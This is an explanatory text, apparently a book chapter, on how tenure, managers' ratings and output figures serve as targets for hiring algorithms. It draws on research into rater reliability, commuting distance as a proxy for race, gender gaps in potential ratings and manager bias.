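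Managers could hire anyone, whatever the colour of their score. For each person hired, the researchers counted one exception for every better-scoring applicant who was not hired. Suppose five green, three yellow and two red applicants apply for two jobs, and the manager hires one green and one yellow. That makes four exceptions, because the yellow was hired ahead of four greens. Hiring both reds would make sixteen, the most possible, because each would be hired ahead of eight better scorers. The manager's exception rate is therefore 4/16, or 25 per cent. The average rate in the study was 22 per cent, and some managers consistently made many more exceptions than others.

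Managers who overruled the test more often hired people who left sooner. Those whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people whose stays were about 6 per cent shorter, even compared with managers at the same location who had similar applicants. If managers had overruled the test because they had noticed something it missed, those who did so most often should have hired people who stayed longer. The test lengthened stays by about 26 per cent at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9 per cent at locations one standard deviation above the average.

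The researchers also looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over but the company hired in a later month. Greens passed over for reds stayed about 14 per cent longer than those reds, and yellows passed over for reds stayed about 12 per cent longer. Greens passed over for yellows stayed 4 per cent longer than those yellows, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overruled the test because they were biased or mistaken. However, the researchers did not randomly assign managers more or less freedom, and they could not see job offers. If a green applicant turned down an offer and the manager then hired a yellow one, this counted as an exception in the data, even though the manager had tried to hire the green applicant. The result still held when the researchers included only cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs,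 where this is less likely. The managers did not usually supervise the people they hired, so they had few chances to find out that they were wrong.

Managers might still have been knowingly accepting shorter tenure to get faster workers. The researchers had counts of tasks completed per hour, such as calls handled, for 62,427 people at six of the companies. The average was 8.4. Managers who made more exceptions did not hire faster workers, and a one-standard-deviation rise in the exception rate is unlikely to have added more than about 0.08 tasks an hour.

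The test clearly predicted who would stay, but not who would work fast. Reds were slightly faster than greens overall, but the difference disappeared among people at the same company. Introducing the test had no clear effect on output per hour. Longer-serving employees completed more tasks per hour, but that may be because people speed up with practice or because slow workers leave. The output figures exclude people who quit before finishing their training.

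### What a longer stay is worth

A hiring test that selects people who stay longer but work no faster still saves money, because replacing an employee is expensive. The more a replacement costs, the more tenure should count in what the algorithm predicts.

Suppose employee A stays 30 months and her work is worth $60 a month to the firm after her wages. Employee B stays 12 months and his is worth $100 a month. Whenever either leaves, the firm pays to recruit and train someone else of the same kind. Over five years, the job needs two people like A or five like B, so A's kind of worker brings in 3,600 minus two replacement costs, and B's kind 6,000 minus five. Per month in the job:

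| Cost of replacing someone | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| $300 | $50 | $75 |
| $800 | $33 | $33 |
| $1,200 | $20 | $0 |

B is the better hire when replacing someone costs less than $800, and A when it costs more. The break-even cost is the difference in monthly value divided by the difference in how often the firm has to replace each person:

(100 − 60) / (1/12 − 1/30) = 800

In every row of the table, a model trained to predict tenure will rank A first, and one trained to predict monthly output will rank B first. Neither label includes the figure that determines whether A or B is the better hire. The calculation assumes that both work at full speed from the first day and that the firm fills a vacancy immediately. Slow training or a long vacancy makes each departure more expensive for the firm, which favours A.

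Xerox, which ran call centres for other companies, spent $5,000 training each agent and needed six months to earn that back, according to Walker's Wall Street Journal article *Big Data Becomes Big Boss* (2012). MIT Technology Review's *The Machine Readable Workforce* (2013) reported that Xerox had 54,000 agents and expected to replace 20,000 of them within the year. Training that many replacements at $5,000 each would cost $100 million.

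These figures also suggest setting the threshold at six months. Spread over a three-month stay, $5,000 comes to $1,667 a month, compared with $833 over six months, $208 over 24 months, and $139 over 36 months. Keeping someone for six months instead of three therefore saves $833 per month worked, while 36 months instead of 24 saves only $69. A label for "stayed six months" captures most of what Xerox stood to gain. A model that ranked people by predicted months in the job would put a likely three-year employee ahead of a slightly better worker who would probably stay for two years.

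Xerox hired a company called Evolv to predict which call-centre workers would stay. Evolv found that previous call-centre experience made no difference but personality did. Creative people tended to last the necessary six months, while inquisitive people often left earlier. Walker reports that Xerox handed all its call-centre hiring to Evolv's software after a half-year trial cut turnover by a fifth. Only people hired at the very start of such a trial could have reached six months before it ended, so unless Xerox followed people for longer, the result mostly concerns early departures. Xerox also told MIT Technology Review that performance had improved by 3 to 4 percentage points on measures such as complaints resolved and call length, but this is the account of Evolv's own customer, without a comparison group.

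### Living too far away

Evolv's data also showed that people who lived further from a call centre were more likely to quit. The Dish's *Data-Driven HR* (2013) repeats the writer Greg Beato's claim that employees who live within ten minutes of work may be 20 per cent more likely to stay six months than those who live 45 minutes or more away.

Commuting distance can stand in for race. Kim (2017), in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work*, points out that discrimination has shaped where people live in many cities, so a hiring algorithm that relied on distance would probably affect racial groups differently. According to Business Management Daily's *Commuting distance*, low-paid jobs in Washington, D.C., tend to cluster in a few rich neighbourhoods, while most poor residents, many of them Black, live on the other side of the city.

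A fairly small difference in tenure between groups can become a large difference in hiring. Suppose 60 per cent of people who live nearby last six months, compared with 50 per cent of those who live far away. If 80 per cent of white applicants and 40 per cent of Black applicants live nearby, 58 per cent of white applicants and 54 per cent of Black applicants would last, a ratio of 0.93. But an employer that accepts only people whose predicted chance of lasting is above 55 per cent accepts everyone nearby and nobody else. It therefore accepts 80 per cent of white applicants and 40 per cent of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.50.

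In 2012, the Wall Street Journal reported that Evolv did not use distance in its US scoring because it could be linked to race. *From What Distance is Discrimination Acceptable?* (2013), a blog post that quotes this passage, says that Evolv later promoted its finding about distance to its clients. Another vendor, Kenexa, also believed that long commutes made people quit, and it asked applicants for call-centre and fast-food jobs to describe their commutes.

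Barocas told the story slightly differently at a talk in 2016. According to Technical.ly, he said that distance was the single best predictor of tenure and that Evolv had asked Xerox to drop it. The newspaper's account describes Evolv's own policy for scoring applicants in the US and does not say that distance was the best predictor. In both accounts, distance predicted quitting and Evolv was worried about race.

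As with the words that Amazon deleted, removing distance from the inputs doesn't change the label, and a model can recover part of the pattern from an applicant's school or last employer. Unlike a manager's unfair rating, the label is accurate. People with long commutes do leave sooner, but it is a mistake to treat that as evidence that they were bad at the job.

Other targets can create the same disadvantage. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) considers a company that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background live further from the city centre and depend on unreliable transport, that definition counts against them even when they do better work than their colleagues.

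Even without software, employers penalise applicants who live far from work. Researchers led by David Phillips at the University of Notre Dame sent more than 2,200 invented résumés to employers with low-paid vacancies in Washington. HR Dive reports that the callback rate fell by 1.1 percentage points for each mile between the applicant's address and the workplace. An employer that abandons its tenure model may therefore go back to managers who also favour applicants living nearby.

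### Other reasons to leave or stay

A good employee may resign because her shifts clash with school hours or because a parent needs care. If women do most of the caring, their tenure labels will be lower on average, and a model may learn this pattern from career breaks or answers about availability. Illness has a similar effect, and the builder must also decide whether sick leave counts as tenure. An employee who spends four months of her first year on sick leave has been on the payroll for twelve months but worked for only eight. Some vendors tried to predict illness more directly. *When the Hiring Boss Is an Algorithm* (2012), a summary of Walker's reporting, lists filing disability claims among the outcomes employers could now predict, along with quitting early and stealing.

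A hostile workplace can shorten one group's tenure without affecting anyone else's. Comparing people at the same branch, as Autor and Scarborough did, removes the effect of a branch that everybody dislikes, but not the effect of a supervisor who drives out only the women. The women at that branch then have shorter tenure than the men, and the records look the same as they would if the women were less committed. The company might learn the real cause by asking people why they left, but someone who needs a reference may not answer honestly.

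People also stay for reasons unrelated to how well they work. An employee with few other options may remain in a job she dislikes and does badly, while a better one leaves for an offer elsewhere. Beato reports that college graduates may be less inclined than other people to stay in a call-centre job. Hoffman and colleagues consider the possibility that in unattractive locations the applicants with the best scores also have the best alternatives, so a manager who wants to avoid retraining might sensibly hire people with fewer alternatives. The researchers checked whether the test worked less well in such places and found that it predicted tenure everywhere. A model trained only on tenure still can't distinguish employees who stay out of loyalty from those who stay for lack of other offers.

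The effect of outside options also changes with the economy. During a recession, people hold on to jobs they would otherwise leave, so a model trained on those years may overestimate how long the next applicants will stay. If a company recruited mainly from one town during the recession and from another afterwards, the model may also predict longer stays for applicants from the first town, even though earlier hires from there stayed because the job market was weak.

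### Where tenure works as a target

Tenure makes the most sense as a target in jobs like those at Xerox, where training is expensive, many people leave before the employer recovers the cost, and competent workers are about equally valuable. It makes much less sense in sales or research, where the best person may be worth several times the average even if she leaves after a year. An employer that knows its replacement cost can do the calculation for A and B with its own figures. If it also has performance records, it can combine them with tenure.

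An employer that chooses tenure should set the threshold near the point where training pays for itself, handle dismissals separately from resignations, and compare people who worked at the same site and started at about the same time. It should also check the impact ratio before using the model, because even an accurate prediction of who will stay can exclude people based on where they live.

An employer can also use the predictions to change the job. Kim notes that the data employers collect for screening can help them find where their own practices disadvantage some groups. If long commutes explain many of the resignations at Maria's call centre, the company could reject applicants who live far away, or it could let them start after the rush hour or work from home.

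## What do managers' ratings measure?

Managers write appraisals to record how well people did their jobs, including parts of the work that nobody otherwise measures. Dates of employment don't show this. Many employers already have years of appraisal scores, and a model can learn to predict them, so the employer has to know what the scores measure.

### From appraisal form to label

Suppose team leaders at Maria's call centre score their staff every December, from 1 (poor) to 5 (outstanding). The builder could train a model to predict the score itself, or to predict whether someone is a "top performer" with a 4 or 5. With the second target, a 3 and a 1 both count as a no, so the model can't learn what separates an adequate employee from a poor one. The yearly cycle also affects who gets a score and how much work it covers. Someone who joins in October is scored on two months' work, much of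 it training, while someone who joins in January and leaves in November gets no score.

Managers also differ in how generously they rate. Suppose Evans and Grant each manage ten equally good people, but Evans gives six of his a 4 or 5 and Grant gives only two people those ratings. As with the harsh branch manager earlier, this does the most harm when the two teams are made up of different kinds of people.

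Some companies try to even out such differences with a forced distribution, which fixes the share of staff who may receive each grade. If only a fifth can get the top grade, Evans and Grant each give it to two people. That is fair if the teams are equally strong, but if the company's four best sellers all work for Evans, two of them lose the top grade and two weaker people on Grant's team get it. The label then records rank within a team, although the model will use it to compare applicants for the whole company.

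Benson, Li and Shue (2022), in *“Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap*, describe a widely used form called the Nine Box. At the North American retail chain they studied, supervisors use it every year to rate each employee from 1 to 3 on performance so far and on potential, meaning what the person could contribute in future. Performance scores often draw on figures, such as whether a store manager's departments met their sales targets or how much stock the shop lost to theft. Supervisors have little formal guidance for rating potential. A builder could use either score as the algorithm's target.

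### When two supervisors rate the same person

Reliability is how closely repeated or independent measurements of the same person agree. To measure the reliability of ratings, researchers usually have two supervisors score the same employees separately and correlate the scores. Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt (1996) pooled the results of many earlier studies in a meta-analysis, *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings*, and found an average correlation of 0.52 between two supervisors' ratings of overall job performance. Supervisors seemed to agree with each other more than employees' peers did.

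Raters always agreed more with their own earlier ratings than with other people's. A manager who undervalues quiet people this month will probably do so next month, so a rater's consistency partly reflects personal quirks. An employer that wants to know whether a score describes the employee should therefore ask how well different raters agree.

For a "top performer" label, 0.52 is rather low. If ratings follow a bell curve and two supervisors each pick the best fifth of the staff, the second will pick only about 45 of every 100 people the first picked. If the second picked at random, the number would be 20.

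The 0.52 figure became a standard one, and Shen (2014) defended it against critics by listing five other estimates, which ranged from 0.45 to 0.60. The newest estimate, 0.65, comes from *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024), which pools 132 samples using a method that keeps the largest studies from dominating. Agreement was lower for managerial jobs (0.57) than for other jobs (0.68), so the paper advises researchers to use a figure for the job in question instead of a single average. At 0.65, the second supervisor would pick about 53 of the 100.

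### How much of a score belongs to the rater?

The correlation between two supervisors' ratings shows how much they disagree, but not why. Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000), in *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings*, tried to divide the variation in ratings among its causes. They used two datasets, covering 2,350 and 2,142 managers. Two bosses, two peers and two subordinates rated each manager on three aspects of performance, and the managers also rated themselves.

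When several raters score several aspects of someone's performance, a statistical model can separate the sources of a score. If all the raters give someone high marks, the model attributes the marks to the person's performance. If only one rater gives her high marks on all three aspects, the model attributes them to that rater's tendencies, which might include being generous to everyone or letting a good overall impression raise every mark (the halo effect). The model treats the remaining variation as random error.

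| Source of the variation in ratings | First data set | Second data set |
|---|---|---|
| The rater's own tendencies | 62% | 53% |
| The performance of the person rated | 21% | 25% |
| Random error | 11% | 18% |

The small remainder depended on the rater's position, such as boss or subordinate. Taken at face value, the results mean that a score depends more than twice as much on who gave it as on who received it.

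Scullen and colleagues' figures do not transfer directly to an annual appraisal, because they come from developmental ratings, which people give to help a manager improve, and many of the raters were not supervisors. An agreement of 0.52 between two supervisors implies that they share about half the variation in their ratings, far more than the 21 to 25 per cent that Scullen and colleagues attribute to performance. Part of the difference probably comes from who gave the ratings and why.

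Critics also dispute what the disagreement means. *Rater source effects are alive and well after all* (Hoffman, Lance and colleagues, 2010) argues that studies of this kind used badly specified models, which hid real differences between the ratings of bosses, peers and subordinates. *Rater source factors represent important subcomponents of the criterion construct space* treats such differences as alternative and "perhaps equally valid perspectives" on someone's performance. For example, a boss may see that a manager meets her deadlines while her staff see that she shouts at them to do it, and both could be right.

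This argument supports collecting ratings from several kinds of people more than it supports relying on one boss. Two bosses might still disagree because each saw different work, but an employer with only one boss's score for each employee can't tell whether it reflects something only that boss saw or just that boss's taste.

### What the correction for unreliability does

Noise in the ratings weakens their correlation with everything else, an effect that statisticians call attenuation. They can estimate what the correlation would have been with error-free ratings:

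corrected correlation = observed correlation / √reliability

Suppose a test correlates 0.25 with supervisors' ratings, and the reliability of the ratings is 0.52. The corrected figure is 0.25/0.72, or about 0.35.

The square root comes from a simple model in which a rating is the sum of a part any supervisor would agree on and one supervisor's own error. Reliability is the agreed part's share of the variance in ratings. The error is unrelated to the test, so it spreads the ratings out without strengthening their link to the test. This multiplies the correlation by the standard deviation of the agreed part divided by that of the ratings, which is the square root of the reliability.

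The assumed reliability noticeably affects the corrected validity. The same test would have a corrected validity of 0.31 with a reliability of 0.65, and 0.28 with a reliability of 0.80. A vendor that reports only a corrected validity coefficient should also state the reliability it assumed. The correction doesn't improve the model, because the model still learns from the noisy labels.

The correction also does not remove bias, because it treats whatever supervisors agree on as true. Suppose that 40 per cent of the variation in ratings at the call centre comes from how well people work, 12 per cent from all the supervisors' preference for a certain accent that has no bearing on the work, and 48 per cent from each supervisor's own error. Two supervisors' ratings then correlate 0.52, because they share the first two parts. A speech test that detects only the accent might correlate 0.25 with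 these ratings. The correction raises this to 0.35, although the test cannot identify good workers. In the formula for label bias given earlier, the correction adjusts for the noise but not for the group-linked error.

The correction can also be too large, because some of the 48 per cent may be real performance that only one supervisor saw. In that case, the ratings contain less error than 0.52 implies. *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability in Supervisor Ratings*, a reanalysis of two samples with 392 and 342 employees, addresses how to interpret the variation associated with the rater.

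### Gaps between groups

*A Reexamination of Black–White Mean Differences in Work Performance*, by McKay and McDaniel, combined 146 studies of supervisors' ratings and personnel records in the largest meta-analysis of the subject up to then. On average, white employees scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than Black employees. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen white employee would outscore a randomly chosen Black employee about 58 per cent of the time.

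A cut-off makes the gap look larger. If an employer sets its "top performer" threshold so that 20 per cent of white employees pass, about 13 per cent of Black employees will pass. That ratio, 0.67, is below the usual 0.8 warning line even before a model is trained on the labels.

Part of the gap may come from the raters. McKay and McDaniel cite an earlier analysis in which white raters scored white employees 0.37 standard deviations higher than Black employees, while Black raters scored Black employees 0.45 higher than white employees. That analysis mixed laboratory experiments with workplace studies and had few results from Black raters, but it suggests that the rater's race can change which group is rated higher.

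If biased raters caused the whole gap, it should disappear from measures that do not depend on a manager's opinion. Roth, Huffcutt and Bobko (2003), in *Ethnic group differences in measures of job performance*, found the reverse. The gaps on objective measures were similar to those in ratings or somewhat larger. McKay and McDaniel list the figures, in standard deviations in favour of white employees:

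| Aspect of performance | Objective measure | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity of work | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Quality of work | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Job knowledge | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Absence | 0.23 | 0.13 |

Some of these averages come from very little data. The objective figure for quantity uses three samples totaling 774 people. Other analyses reached different results. Ford, Kraiger and Schechtman (1986), in *Study of Race Effects in Objective Indices and Subjective Evaluations of Performance*, made a cleaner comparison by using only samples that had both kinds of measure for the same employees, and found nearly equal gaps of 0.21 and 0.20. A 2002 analysis by Chung-Yan and Cronshaw found gaps of 0.12 on objective measures and 0.30 in ratings, which is much more consistent with rater bias.

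So a rating gap alone doesn't prove that the raters were biased. The lower-rated group may have had less training or worse equipment, or may work in jobs where everybody scores lower. These causes can be as unfair as a prejudiced manager, but they lower actual performance, and replacing the manager would not remove them. In one large dataset that McKay and McDaniel describe, most of the gap disappeared when researchers compared employees with similar cognitive test scores, education and experience. This doesn't show that the employer was fair, since unequal access to schooling or earlier jobs may have caused those differences. Objective measures can also reflect unfair treatment. For example, women may produce less at a firm that is hostile to them.

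Equal ratings don't prove fairness either. If women do better work than men and receive the same scores, the raters have underrated the women. McKay and McDaniel also take seriously the possibility that raters raise scores because they worry about legal scrutiny. This could hide a real difference in performance.

Managers may also use different evidence for different groups. Kraiger and Ford (1990), in *The Relation of Job Knowledge, Job Performance, and Supervisory Ratings*, combined 25 studies and found that ratings correlated more strongly with measures of work performance for Black employees than for white employees. If that holds at a firm, ratings there are a weaker measure of work performance for white employees, even if both groups have the same average rating.

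The gap between two groups' ratings can differ in size, and even in direction, depending on which part of the rating form the builder uses. In a study of US Army soldiers that McKay and McDaniel cite, white soldiers received higher ratings for technical skill and effort, while Black soldiers received higher ratings for military bearing. An overall score combines such aspects using weights that perhaps nobody chose deliberately.

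### Rated low for potential, then high for performance

Researchers can learn more about ratings by following employees after they are rated. Benson and colleagues did this using records of 29,809 management-track employees from 2009 to 2015. Women received higher performance ratings than men and were 7.4 per cent more likely to get the top rating. But they were 28 per cent less likely to get the highest rating for potential and 12 per cent more likely to get the lowest. They were also 13 per cent less likely to be promoted, and the difference in ratings for potential accounts for up to half of that gap.

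The researchers used the next year's reviews to test whether supervisors had good reason to doubt the women's future performance. Women earned higher performance ratings that year than men who had previously received the same ratings for both performance and potential. This was true of people who stayed in the same job and of people who were promoted. Even so, the supervisors again rated the women's potential too low.

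The women were also no more likely to leave than the men. They took leaves of absence more often, but too rarely to explain the gap. Men were more likely to quit when the company passed them over for promotion, and supervisors seemed to know it. Benson and colleagues suggest that supervisors gave some men high potential ratings partly to keep them. In the summary published with their data in 2025, they name stereotyping as the other mechanism behind the gap. A label that partly reflects a manager's fear of losing someone is a clear case of criterion contamination.

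The study's weak point is that the later outcome is itself mostly a manager's rating. Supervisors might have given women generous performance scores to encourage them or to make up for their low scores on potential. The researchers think this unlikely because employees never saw their ratings, and because high performance ratings raised women's chances of promotion about as much as men's. Women also outperformed men on detailed sales figures, which were available for some sales staff. The study covers a single company, although the form is common in large organisations.

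All else being equal, a hiring model trained on this form's performance ratings would favour women slightly, while one trained on its potential ratings would favour men. An employer looking for future managers could easily think potential is the more suitable target.

In the researchers' simulations, promoting people without regard to potential or gender nearly closed the promotion gap but lowered the later performance of those promoted, because the potential ratings were informative as well as biased. Raising the potential scores of women who had top performance ratings closed the gap and improved predicted performance, though the researchers warn that managers might respond by giving women lower scores. They found no clear evidence that women would do better with a female manager. Female managers had smaller gender gaps in their ratings but also gave everyone lower scores for potential.

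### The ratings behind the research on hiring

Research on whether hiring tests work also mostly depends on managers' opinions, so an employer who buys a test backed by that research may not avoid the problem. Researchers most often measure job performance with supervisors' ratings, according to *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings*.

*Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) re-examined the evidence on the main selection methods. One of its largest sources is research on the General Aptitude Test Battery, which the US Employment Service checked in more than 700 studies over several decades. The vast majority of those studies used supervisors' ratings to measure job performance, generally on one standard form.

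Earlier reviewers had corrected the results for both unreliable ratings and range restriction. For cognitive tests, the observed correlation in one group of studies was 0.28. Dividing by √0.60 gave 0.36, and a correction for range restriction then raised it by 42 per cent to 0.51, a figure that psychologists quoted for decades. Sackett and colleagues argue that the second correction was far too large. Most studies tested people already in the job, whom the employer had chosen by some other method, so their test scores had lost little of their range. The researchers therefore dropped or reduced that correction for many methods, a decision that some other psychologists dispute. They kept the correction for unreliable ratings:

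| Selection method | Observed correlation | Estimate of Sackett and colleagues | Standard estimate from 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Work sample | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Years of experience | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.18 |

Sackett and colleagues generally assumed a reliability of 0.60 for studies that had no figure of their own. Using 0.52 instead raises the estimate for structured interviews to 0.45 and for cognitive tests to 0.33, but hardly changes the order of the methods. They note that a minority of psychologists object to using agreement between raters in this way at all.

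Neither reliability figure measures what the ratings leave out or get wrong, which is the more serious uncertainty. The 0.42 for structured interviews estimates how well they predict the part of a rating that supervisors agree on. Interviewers and supervisors both form impressions of people, and if they like the same kind of person, some of that correlation is shared taste. The studies still show that structured interviews predict supervisors' ratings much better than unstructured ones do, but they are weaker evidence that the methods would rank in the same order against another criterion.

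### What ratings can add, and how to improve them

Ratings can capture parts of performance that counts miss. Viswesvaran and Ones (2000), in *Perspectives on Models of Job Performance*, include citizenship behaviour, such as helping colleagues, in job performance. If an experienced agent at the call centre spends an afternoon helping a new colleague deal with angry customers, her own sales fall that day, but a supervisor who saw her helping can give her credit. A supervisor can also recognise a sensible decision that turned out badly, or a month of good figures that was due entirely to luck. Viswesvaran and Ones also argue that the halo effect alone doesn't explain why people who score well on one aspect of a job tend to score well on others. Another reason may be that some people are good at most aspects of the job.

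Employers can make ratings more reliable by averaging several of them. If raters make independent errors, the reliability of the average is:

*n* × *r* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Here *n* is the number of raters and *r* the reliability of one. If one supervisor's rating has a reliability of 0.52, the average of two supervisors' ratings has a reliability of 0.68, three 0.76 and four 0.81. One of the analyses that Sackett and colleagues used assumed 0.60 for a single rater and 0.79 for several. But few employees have three supervisors who know their work well, and a second rating from someone who has barely met the employee adds little.

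The purpose of the rating may also matter. The 1998 review estimated the validity of structured interviews at 0.51, using only studies in which supervisors had given ratings specifically for the research. Across all the studies, the figure was 0.44. The studies may have differed in other ways, but supervisors have less reason to distort a rating that will not affect anyone's pay or promotion. An employer could ask supervisors for separate, confidential ratings to train its model, and first teach them to use shared definitions and examples of good and poor work.

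Averaging supervisors' ratings does not remove a prejudice that the supervisors share. In the accent example, 12 per cent of the variation in a single supervisor's ratings comes from the accent. When the call centre averages the ratings of three supervisors, their individual errors partly cancel out, so the accent's share rises to 18 per cent and the share that comes from good work rises from 40 to 59 per cent. The average is a better label overall, despite the accent's larger share. To detect the prejudice, the employer needs a measure of the work that does not come from the supervisors.

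## Are output and sales figures a more objective target?

Sales totals and production logs are the obvious measures of work that do not come from supervisors. A supermarket till counts the items a cashier scans whether or not her manager likes her. But even an exact count depends partly on conditions she doesn't control, and a developer who uses it as a hiring target attributes all of it to her.

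### What goes into a sales figure

Suppose Maria's call centre counts the contracts each agent sells. The builder would first divide by hours worked, because otherwise part-time staff would look like poor sellers. Many other things still affect the rate:

| Influence on the count | Example |
|---|---|
| Territory | One agent calls a district where a rival is cheaper |
| Shift | More people answer the phone in the evening |
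| Equipment | An old computer takes 20 seconds to open each customer's record |
| Colleagues | An experienced neighbour helps a beginner with difficult sales |
| Customers | Some hang up when they hear a foreign accent |
| Manager | One team leader coaches new agents between calls, and another ignores them |

Records from a French supermarket chain, analysed in *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Glover, Pallais and Pariente, 2017), show some of these effects. New cashiers scanned 18.5 items a minute on average, but 1.2 fewer on Sundays, and were also slower on early shifts. The paper also cites an earlier study in which cashiers worked harder when colleagues they valued could notice it.

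Bad shifts, like a harsh branch manager, distort comparisons between groups when they mainly affect one group. At the French chain, senior cashiers could ask for particular hours and new ones could not. If members of one group joined a company more recently, they may get worse shifts, and their sales figures will then be lower for that reason alone.

### Adjusting for the shift

The usual remedy is to compare people who worked under the same conditions. Suppose Hughes works mornings at the call centre and Irwin works evenings:

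| | Hughes, mornings | Irwin, evenings |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts per shift | 11 | 15 |
| Average for everyone on that shift | 10 | 16 |
| Difference from the average | +1 | −1 |

Irwin sells more, but after the adjustment Hughes looks like the better seller. The adjusted ranking is correct only if the agents on the two shifts are equally good. If the company gives evening work to its best agents, the adjustment penalises Irwin for having strong colleagues, as a forced distribution of ratings would.

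An employer can use agents who work both shifts to separate the effect of the shift from differences between people. Suppose these agents average 12 contracts in the morning and 15 in the evening. The evening shift then adds three contracts, and the other three contracts in the six-contract gap between the averages come from who works when. Irwin's 15 evening contracts correspond to 12 in the morning, so she is ahead of Hughes after all. Economists do the same calculation with a regression that gives each person and each shift or site its own constant, called a fixed effect. The method needs enough people who switch shifts or sites, and it assumes that the shift or site affects them as it affects everyone else. If nobody ever moves between two branches, the employer can't tell whether one sells more because of the branch itself or because of its staff.

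Even a correct adjustment for shift and site doesn't remove differences between people on the same shift, including those caused by customers' prejudice. Suppose every agent makes 100 calls and sells to 12 per cent of the people who listen. If 10 of the 100 customers hang up on a foreign accent, an agent with that accent sells 10.8 contracts on average instead of 12. This happens on every shift and at every site, so the employer would mistake the customers' prejudice for the agent's lack of skill.

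### Cashiers who could not choose their managers

A manager's prejudice can also lower output, and Glover and colleagues measured by how much. They studied 204 new cashiers on six-month contracts in 34 of the chain's shops. A computer program set shifts to match expected demand and the preferences of senior staff, so the new cashiers worked under different managers on different days and could not choose which. French law forbids asking workers about their ethnicity, so specialists went by the cashiers' names and classified 28 per cent as being of North African or sub-Saharan African origin.

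The researchers measured the managers' bias with an implicit association test. Each manager sorts a mix of French names, North African names and words such as "reliable" and "incompetent" to the left or right of a screen as quickly as possible. In one round, the North African names go on the same side as the negative words, and in another, the French names do. Researchers interpret faster sorting in the first of these rounds as a sign that the manager associates North African names with bad work. By the usual thresholds, 66 per cent of the managers showed moderate to severe bias and 9 per cent showed little or none.

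The researchers then looked at how each cashier's work changed from one manager to another, and compared the change for minority cashiers with the change for everyone else. If biased managers were simply worse at managing, both groups would suffer. The table gives the extra change for minority cashiers when their manager was one standard deviation more biased:

| Measure | Average for all cashiers | Extra change for minority cashiers |
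|---|---|---|
| Absence | 1.6% of shifts | +1.0 percentage point |
| Time worked, compared with the schedule | About equal | −3.3 minutes |
| Items scanned per minute | 18.5 | −0.28 |
| Time between customers | 28.7 seconds | +1.2 seconds |

The real effects may be larger because the association test is not very reliable. When people take it twice, their scores correlate at only about 0.56. If the error is random, it shrinks the estimates by a factor of about 1.8 (1/0.56).

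Glover and colleagues conclude that biased managers probably avoided talking to minority cashiers, who then put in less effort. The managers do not seem to have treated them harshly. In a later survey, which half of the former cashiers answered, minority cashiers did not report that biased managers disliked them or gave them worse tills. They said these managers gave them less cleaning, the job cashiers like least. Minority cashiers were also less likely to remember biased managers, and cashiers in general scanned about 1.5 more items a minute under managers they later remembered.

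The managers took the test about 17 months after the shifts, so taking it cannot have changed how they behaved during them. The researchers say they can't fully rule out that a manager's bad experiences with minority cashiers shaped the score, but they consider this unlikely, partly because most of the managers had been in their shops for more than ten years and had supervised hundreds of other people.

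### An accurate count can carry discrimination

Glover and colleagues estimate that majority cashiers served an average of 162 customers a day and minority cashiers about 3 more, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On days with unbiased managers, minority cashiers served about 14 more, or 9 per cent. That estimate is based on only 301 daily records, and the plausible range is from about 4 to 23.

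Although the tills counted correctly, output figures for minority cashiers would combine their own ability with the effect of managers who ignored them. A builder who trained a model on average output would conclude that the groups are equally good. The model might still correctly predict each group's output under the same managers.

The equal averages may also hide a stricter hiring standard. Among minority cashiers, 16 per cent had studied beyond secondary school, compared with 5 per cent of the others. Glover and colleagues think the chain may have learned from experience that minority staff produced less than their qualifications suggested, and so asked for better qualifications. Head office and each shop's chief cashier made the hiring decisions, and they could have raised the standard without being prejudiced themselves. A model that learns from qualifications and output, and can infer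 ethnicity, might likewise predict lower output for minority applicants than for others with the same qualifications.

Adjusting for the manager in the usual way would not remove the problem. Suppose manager Jones supervises seven majority cashiers, who scan 19 items a minute, and three minority cashiers, who scan 18. Everyone under manager King scans 18.7. Both teams average 18.7, so the adjustment changes nothing and Jones's minority cashiers keep their low labels. In the French shops too, biased managers did not have worse results overall, so the firm may have had no reason to notice the bias.

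An employer that rotates staff among managers can look for the pattern without testing anyone's attitudes, by checking whether the gap between groups widens under particular managers. But each manager may supervise too few minority employees for a reliable answer, and the check won't detect the pattern if all the managers behave like Jones.

### The half of the job that nobody counts

Output and sales counts also leave out parts of the job, a problem known as criterion deficiency. The omission does more damage when employees can raise the count by neglecting those parts, and they have a reason to do so if the employer rewards only what it can measure. Economists call this the multitask problem, and the standard reference is a 1991 paper by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom.

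Suppose agents at the call centre split an eight-hour day between selling new contracts and talking to customers who want to cancel. An hour of selling brings in two contracts, and an hour with unhappy customers saves three. The company then introduces a bonus for new contracts:

| | Hours selling | Hours with unhappy customers | New contracts | Contracts saved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
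| Before the bonus | 4 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| After the bonus | 7 | 1 | 14 | 3 | 17 |

Recorded sales rise by 75 per cent, but the company ends up with fewer customers. If the company trains a hiring model on recorded sales, an agent who ignored the bonus and kept to the old routine will get one of the lowest labels, although she is worth more to it than her colleagues. The model will give higher scores to applicants who resemble the agents who neglected half the job.

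Chalfin, Danieli and colleagues (2016), in *Productivity and Selection of Human Capital with Machine Learning*, use the term omitted payoff bias for the harm that results when an organisation cares about several things and its algorithm predicts only one. How bad it is depends on the correlation between the counted and uncounted parts of the job. Suppose a model picks people who are one standard deviation better at the counted part. If the two parts correlate at *r*, these people will differ by about *r* standard deviations on the uncounted part, so the employer's total gain is roughly:

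1 + *w* × *r*

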